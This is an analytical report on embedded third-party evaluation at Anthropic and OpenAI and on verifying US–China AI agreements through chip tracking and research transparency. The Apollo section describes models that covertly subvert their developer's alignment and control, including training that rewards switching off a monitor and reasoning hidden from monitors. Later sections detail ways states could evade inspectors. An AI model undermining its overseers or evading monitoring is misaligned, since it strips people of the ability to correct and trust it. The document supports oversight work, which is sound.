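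In late September, President Donald Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It also seems to ask for less than Altman had offered, since an auditor can assess a company's practices without anything like an employee's access.

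### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* said that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

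OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are most detailed for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developer |
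| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Material outside the agreed claims, models and periods, or material that raises problems of security, intellectual property or feasibility |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
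| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Both agreements prevent the company from simply suppressing an unfavourable conclusion. They differ mainly in how much the evaluators can examine and how much of their evidence readers will see. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can have the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions redacted, as long as it does not request this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo could then have to publish a serious conclusion without showing readers the evidence for it.

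Apollo also may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was off for a week, Apollo could check the monitoring records and report any gap it found. If the records were missing, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

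This rule is defensible because employees can be wrong and a formal statement puts the company on record. A false statement about catastrophic risk might also expose OpenAI to a penalty under SB 53. But staff are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the records do not show, and the rule gives OpenAI the most control in those cases.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could also matter, because architecture helps determine how much of a model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought, and so how much a monitor can catch by reading it. A source told Reuters that evaluators and companies often get stuck on this kind of problem, since information valuable to competitors can also be relevant to a model's risks.

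Most of Anthropic's evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Organisations in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Anthropic lists the freedom to publish without prior restrictions among four conditions for evaluating frontier models, and the lowest tier does not meet that condition. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

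The other three organisations at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits on access and resources. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring separately. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models in the later stages of training. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of its findings.

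### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several researchers said that these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that he had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow. An ordinary employee can usually ask a colleague in another team what is going on, but Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

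The restriction also affects employees who have something to report. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts an Apollo researcher, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation may therefore decide not to contact Apollo. SB 53 protects certain reports to government officials and to people with responsibility inside the company, but an outside evaluator is probably neither.

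OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and had a process for getting statements from the company about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The company also said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

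Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He also praised OpenAI for choosing credible partners and for doing this voluntarily. Both points seem fair. OpenAI has let outsiders see checkpoints, source code and training data that a public report would almost certainly leave out. But "employee-like" is a poor description of Apollo's position, because an employee does not usually have a list of approved colleagues or need the company to attest to what they have heard.

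### How Apollo tests a developer's claims

An evaluator with six people and four months cannot examine everything a frontier developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or disprove one at a time. Auditors in other high-risk industries work similarly. This gives evaluators a reason to request particular records and shows readers which claims held up.

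Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about models that scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developer did not intend. It concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine how its developer aligns and controls it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence to continue safely, and it will assess versions of all four in the OpenAI pilot.

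**Training did not encourage subversion.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. If switching off a monitor improves the score, training will make that behaviour more likely, whatever the developer intended. Apollo will have access to relevant code and data, and to the available reasoning and rewards from training runs, so it can look for cases where training rewarded bad behaviour.

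**Strong tests do not bring out subversion.** Apollo can put models in situations where undermining their developer would help them reach a goal, and see what they do. It can also question intermediate checkpoints, which may show when a tendency first appeared.

**Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Testing this claim requires records of real work, including behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. One clear example would disprove it, but finding none in a sample would not prove it. Suppose evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempts. If one session in 1,000 contained an attempt, the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the evaluators could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But in a company that ran a million sessions a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly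 a thousand attempts a day.

**People or monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.** The claim about internal use depends partly on this one. If the evaluators in the example recognised only half of the attempts they saw, the same clean result would rule out only rates above about one in 500, and it would rule out almost nothing if the models could hide their reasoning completely.

Apollo's October version says subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the pilot's says it "would be detectable". The first wording is a claim about the monitoring a company has in place, whereas the second could be true even if the company's monitor were switched off. The difference may only be a matter of drafting.

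Evaluators who test claims may miss a danger that nobody made a claim about. Apollo reduces this problem by choosing the claims itself, though its access is limited to the models and periods it agreed with OpenAI. METR's work at OpenAI is more open-ended within a single training run, so the two assessments may catch different things. OpenAI could also fail to respond to a disproved claim. Apollo has warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

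### From contracts to required audits

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners have desks inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas AI companies select their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Neither Altman's pledge nor the White House Accord gives the public a way to enforce those terms.

State legislatures have begun to write outside assessment into law. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. California's legislature removed the same requirement from SB 53, but the state has since adopted a framework for independent assessments in SB 813. A required audit would solve the problem of silent exit, since everyone would know which companies had to have one. It would not by itself give auditors good access. A firm that read a company's documents for a week each year could satisfy a weak law while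 learning less than Apollo might in its four months.

Legislators could take the details from evaluators' own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1, and METR's pilot was an early use of it. The forum wants such conditions to be standardised, codified and enforced. On 14 October, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. If a law required these things, evaluators would no longer have to give up one of them to get another when negotiating with a company that could turn them away.

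### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Several people told NPR that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future access could lose it by publishing bad news. METR's account of its pilot shows how such pressure can influence evaluators even when no one acts dishonestly. The staff's desire to keep good relationships affected which redactions they challenged.

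Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

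Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. The forum's letter would rule out an evaluator that has other significant business with the developer, so whether Faculty qualifies depends on how much business Accenture and Anthropic do together. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers would avoid this conflict, though it would still need their permission to work inside their companies.

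A common fund could make evaluators' pay depend less on what they find. If every frontier developer had to contribute and an independent body assigned the evaluators, a company could not punish an evaluator for its findings by hiring another. The forum asks for arrangements that would leave evaluators confident of their funding after an unflattering report, though it does not prescribe a common fund.

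There are also few evaluators. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI had named six organisations by late November: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. METR works at both companies and led the four-company pilot. This gives it an unusually good view of the industry, but a mistake in its methods could affect several assessments at once, and a dispute with one developer could deprive the public of one of the few groups able to do the work.

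The shortage also weakens the evaluators' bargaining position. People from Transluce and SecureBio had signed the September letter in a personal capacity. It called for evaluators to have full editorial control and access like that of senior employees. Within weeks, SecureBio was working under terms that let Anthropic decide whether SecureBio could publish, and Transluce later joined a programme with narrower access than the signatories had wanted. An organisation that refuses such terms may learn nothing, and the company can offer the place to another evaluator.

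## The view that rival states should verify each other's computing

Embedded evaluators enter a company by invitation, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to invite the other's inspectors to study its most advanced models. Supporters of compute verification want rival states to start by inspecting chips, which reveals less than inspecting models. The two governments would agree on a rule for large training runs, perhaps that nobody trains a model above a certain size without testing it for dangerous abilities. Each would then check how the other was using its chips.

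Chips are a good place to start because a developer who wants to finish a training run of 10^26 operations quickly needs tens of thousands of specialised ones, with the buildings, electricity and cooling to match. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that it does 4 × 10^14 useful ones. A group of 100,000 such chips does 4 × 10^19 operations a second and completes the run in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips the run takes 290 days, and with 1,000 it takes nearly eight years. Faster chips lower these numbers in proportion.

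The chips also come from few places. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) noted that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips as fine as those used for efficient training. Most buyers are data-centre operators, which could keep track of their chips and report any sales.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that writes malware, and only the code and data differ. Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system that would let inspectors find out afterwards which training runs had used a chip.

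### How Shavit's scheme works

1. Governments monitor the chip factories and keep a directory of who owns each chip, which they update when a chip changes hands.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the basic software built into it) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The firmware calculates a hash of it and saves the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
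3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
4. The inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site.
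5. The developer loads the full record onto a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with what the developer recorded.
6. If the record holds up, the software checks whether the run kept to the rules, for instance on total compute, types of data or scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

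The snapshots have to come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in weights from a compliant run just beforehand. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. That piece is enough to fingerprint the training run because it contains millions or billions of numbers that a different run would almost certainly not reproduce. The inspectors learn whether a run complied without seeing the data or weights.

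### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a state misuses 1 percent of its chips, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of the misused ones is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who check 300 chips therefore have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misused chip, whether the state owns a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

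A misused chip provides evidence only if it has saved a snapshot. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days on average, which leaves a 5 percent chance that a chip saves none in a month. This lowers the chance of catching the state in the example slightly, to 94 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 314 chips to get back to 95 percent. In general, to succeed with probability p, inspectors must sample at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − mq) chips, where m is the share of chips misused and q is the probability that a misused chip has saved a snapshot.

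A state might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. If it used 0.1 percent of its chips for ten months, a sample of 300 would probably miss all the chips involved. But inspectors who took a new sample every month would have checked 3,000 chips by the end of the run, and their chance of missing every chip involved would again be about 5 percent (0.999^3000). Shavit calculated that stretching out a run hardly improves the odds of avoiding detection, though in this example inspectors might catch the violation much later.

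The size of the forbidden run matters more. Shavit worked out how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a year-long run within a month of its end:

| Operations in the run | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
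| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume H100s working at full speed. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A world with 100 million such chips would need ten times as many inspectors to catch runs of the same size.

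The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from early in a run looks the same as one from a smaller, legal run. Inspectors can compensate by halving the size they aim to catch. They may want to aim lower still, to catch a run before it finishes, because a state that has the weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on ordinary consumer hardware.

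### Whether a developer could forge the record

Confirming that the training record is genuine is harder than the sampling. Because of small hardware errors, repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights, so the inspectors' software must accept a near match, which leaves room for forgery. Researchers had already fooled the earlier method on which Shavit built. A state would be a more dangerous forger than the kind that method was meant to stop, because it would know the true record and might use more compute to forge a false one than it had used for the original run.

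A developer could crudely lie by claiming that a snapshot taken during training shows the model's random starting weights, or by reporting one long run as many short ones. Shavit would prevent both by requiring developers to generate the starting weights with a known procedure that inspectors could repeat. Developers could also commit to their data and settings by having the chips log a hash of them before training begins. It would then be very hard to invent a record that fits the snapshots, because developers could not know in advance what the snapshots would contain.

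This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its data during training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. In the meantime, inspectors could keep some tests secret so that a forger would not know which mistakes might expose a false record.

Chips used for AI can also run climate models and other scientific calculations, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from monitoring. Inspectors could then confirm only that a state had not cheated on the chips it let them monitor, and a state that planned to cheat would presumably use the others.

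### Six layers of verification

Because any one method may fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ones. Inspectors would use them to check that a state's declared training runs are what it says they are and that it has no undeclared ones. The methods are at very different stages of development.

| Layer | How it works | Does it exist? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
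| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of their own work | Partly; some features are common, but important technical problems remain | A state may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No, but some versions could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
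| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much work a data centre does, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | No, but they could be added to existing data centres | Inspectors probably need a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | A small, loyal group may keep its secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | People may lie convincingly |
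| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three independent layers of verification each have a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why several mediocre methods may be worth having. The calculation fails if one trick defeats all three layers. A corrupt chip supplier might disable the logging on every chip, but it could not stop an engineer from talking to an inspector.

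Sensors would allow something like bookkeeping for compute. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days to account for in a 30-day month. If its owner can prove what the chips did for 2.7 million of those chip-days, 300,000 remain unexplained. At the rate used earlier, that is enough for about 10^25 operations, too few for a run of 10^26. But ten months of such gaps would be enough, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across months.

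An owner could also cheat by understating how efficiently it used its chips. Suppose it declares that a run took 28 days at 30 percent of the chips' full speed. If the chips actually ran at 40 percent, the run needed only 21 days, and the owner had a week left for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists estimating the best speed a data centre could reach as an unsolved research problem.

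### Where inspectors can stand in for technology

Most of the technical methods for verification are years from being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is still fairly optimistic about verification, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. It examines three goals.

The simplest check is to find out where the chips are. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip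 appear to be somewhere else. The method therefore probably needs more secure chips, or a secure processor added to existing ones.

The next goal is to show that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. Inspectors could repeat part of its declared work, but only once both sides have a data centre they trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips, for example by giving a group of 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that goes into and out of a finished model, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

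A more ambitious option is to place a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Physical inspection helps least with the remaining goal, confirming that the model tested is the one a country is using, because an inspector cannot tell which model a server is running by looking at it. The only remaining method is the comparison of hashes described earlier, which depends on secure chips.

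### What MIRI would have each side declare and inspect

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

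The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could carry out smaller ones freely. US state laws begin to apply only to runs 100 times larger than the treaty's limit. The ban would have prevented DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

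Owners would have to report their chips, and governments would gather the chips into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A private owner could therefore cross the lower threshold without a monitored facility, but could not realistically cross the upper one alone.

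At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, which the treaty would allow. As chips with reliable built-in monitoring became available, there would be fewer inspections. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports with challenge inspections, visits to sites that another party suspects.

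The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make verification harder. This restriction is much more difficult to check, since a new training method may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods including interviews and whistleblowers.

The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, creating some openings for authoritarian abuse and risking leaks of sensitive information. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race to superintelligence, though readers who think extinction very unlikely will probably disagree. They also accept that no government is currently willing to adopt the treaty.

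### How a state might get around the inspectors

A state could hide some of its chips. By the arithmetic above, about 8,000 missing H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of a national stock of 10 million chips, so the count would have to be very accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. This helps with new chips, but by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of those lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may never locate some of them. Shavit accepted that, because of these chips, inspectors cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size.

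Tracking chips from the factory also requires access to factories, including those in China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. As they catch up, the United States will learn less about China's stock of chips from export records and will depend more on China's consent to factory access.

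Training could also take place at many sites at once. Under MIRI's limits, 100 unmonitored groups of 16 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because chips in different places exchange data slowly, but researchers keep finding ways to reduce the loss. Shavit's scheme still works when a run uses several data centres, as long as inspectors can sample the chips in all of them. A run on consumer chips would be harder to verify, because nobody tracks those chips. In 2023 an H100 could exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips and a leading gaming chip only 64, which made large runs on gaming chips slow and expensive. If that changed, governments could monitor the powerful network switches that such a run might need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that,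 because of distributed training, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit more gradually. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a state could do with 1.25 × 10^25 operations what once took 10^26. The limit would have to fall by a factor of eight to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to check roughly eight times as many chips. Shavit replied that the largest training runs, which are easier to detect, will probably still produce the models society has had least time to adapt to. That reply is reasonable if governments mainly want to slow the arrival of new abilities, but smaller developers could still reach the same abilities later. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they are the hardest part of its treaty for inspectors to verify.

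Finally, a state could disguise training as inference, which is the ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors who measured only power consumption would probably struggle to detect this. Limiting connections makes conventional training inefficient, but in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks just like serving customers. A slow connection might be enough to send those answers to another site, where other chips update the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of existing data, but acknowledges that agreements may later have to cover inference and reinforcement learning too. For inference, it suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

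### Tracking chips without an agreement

The United States already tries to control where advanced chips go and who uses them, for its own purposes. Its export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with a new rule, which it said would stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions (BIS 2026).

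Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. At the working rate used earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A company that rented 700 chips from each of 20 data centres could finish in about seven months, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under the rule, exporters are also expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers.

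The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which are two of the first figures an international inspector would want.

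These measures may give Washington a better idea of where American chips are, but they do not verify anything in the sense Shavit meant. Exporters and data centres mostly check their own customers, and China learns nothing about American computing in return. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the Chinese government objected to the rule. Export controls could still make a later agreement easier, since there would be fewer places to inspect if fewer countries held large numbers of chips, but they could also make China less willing to sign one.

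### What the United States and China have agreed

An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for verification tools of this kind. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have so far agreed to much less. After they met in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. Neither the dialogue nor the channel involves inspecting chips.

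Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An obvious case would be a Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

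A message through the channel saying that the attack was an accident could help, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Fearon described this problem with unsupported claims between rivals. Logs from the chips that ran the agents would be better evidence, if the other side had reason to believe the logs. Shavit's scheme uses snapshots to verify training runs, but similar snapshots could show which model a chip had been running.

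Verification also requires an agreed rule, and the two countries have not agreed on any limit to training. In September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was objecting to sharing technology, and inspectors could largely avoid such sharing if the methods for keeping secrets work. His refusal to slow down is a bigger obstacle, because it leaves inspectors without a limit to enforce.

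Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Afterwards, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

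The most specific result came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Counting chips would not help verify the agreement, because a data centre looks the same whether a person approves an attack or a model orders it alone.

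Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some of the preparation for verification does not need a treaty. Shavit suggested that companies could publish hashes of their training records and let nonprofits and government bodies practise inspecting their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes, with specialists trying to defeat each method before a state relies on it. If governments leave this work until a crisis persuades them to negotiate, they will have to begin by letting each other's inspectors into their data centres to count chips and put up cameras.

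## The view that rivals should share all their AI research

Inspectors who count chips can estimate how much computing a rival has, but they learn little about what its researchers have discovered. A state could obey every limit on computing and still find a training method that put it far ahead. MIRI would ban research that might lead to such a discovery. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, would allow much of this research but require companies to publish it as they go.

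The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Under this policy, which the project calls total research transparency, companies would publish to the whole world, not just to the other side's inspectors.

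### What outsiders could see and run

The project's supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, gives the details. Companies would train models and run experiments in research data centres, and would serve customers mainly from separate centres that could run only approved models. They would still own both kinds of centre, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the research centres logged their activities.

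| Material | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Code, model designs, training methods, chains of thought and records of experiments | Anyone who asks, within a limit on outgoing data |
| Partly trained models | Anyone who buys computing time in the research centre could experiment on them there |
| Weights, some training data and some settings | Nobody could view them directly, including the company's own staff |
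| Finished models | Customers |
| Customers' conversations | Not public, though companies would log some of them |

An outsider who bought computing time would have the same access as a company's own researchers. A university group could watch a training run as it happened, test an unfinished model for deception, or ask an AI to search the logs and write a report. The group could also run an experiment that the company would rather avoid.

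The weights would stay closed because a leak would help secret projects and make misuse easier. As one layer of protection, the research centres would send out only about 1 megabyte of data a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it at that speed would take 23 days. But users would have to bid for space on the connection, and a copy of everything sent would go into a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary results. A thief using 1 percent of the connection would need more than six years.

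Customers would have less privacy than the table might suggest. Companies would log all use of AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and only models behind the frontier could run without a record. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the plan caps unrecorded use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, compared with 100 billion for recorded use. Governments could therefore see much of what people do with AI. A member of the project replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

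### How a visible practice would become a rule

Plan A would have each country regulate its own companies, without a world regulator. Everyone could see what the others were doing and object to it.

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it works. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice. The technique could be worth a lot of money, but developers' pre-release tests would mean little if a model could gain new abilities after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

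The critical essay objects that this is not a procedure for making decisions. The agreement would also let each country destroy much of the other's computing if the deal broke down, though it would lose its own as a result, so a dispute the two leaders failed to settle could do great damage. The essay contrasts this arrangement with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce outcomes that differ from what the stronger side could force on the weaker.

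The project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought countries would do better working things out as they went with shared information than without it. That seems right but incomplete. A government would probably want to know how it could win or lose an argument before it gave a rival so much power over its economy.

### Why the plan also needs to track chips

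Open research in known data centres would achieve little if a state did its most important work somewhere else. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two countries would prevent this:

1. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, and inspectors from both countries would check that the chips went only to licensed customers.
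2. They would find the existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
3. They would move those chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

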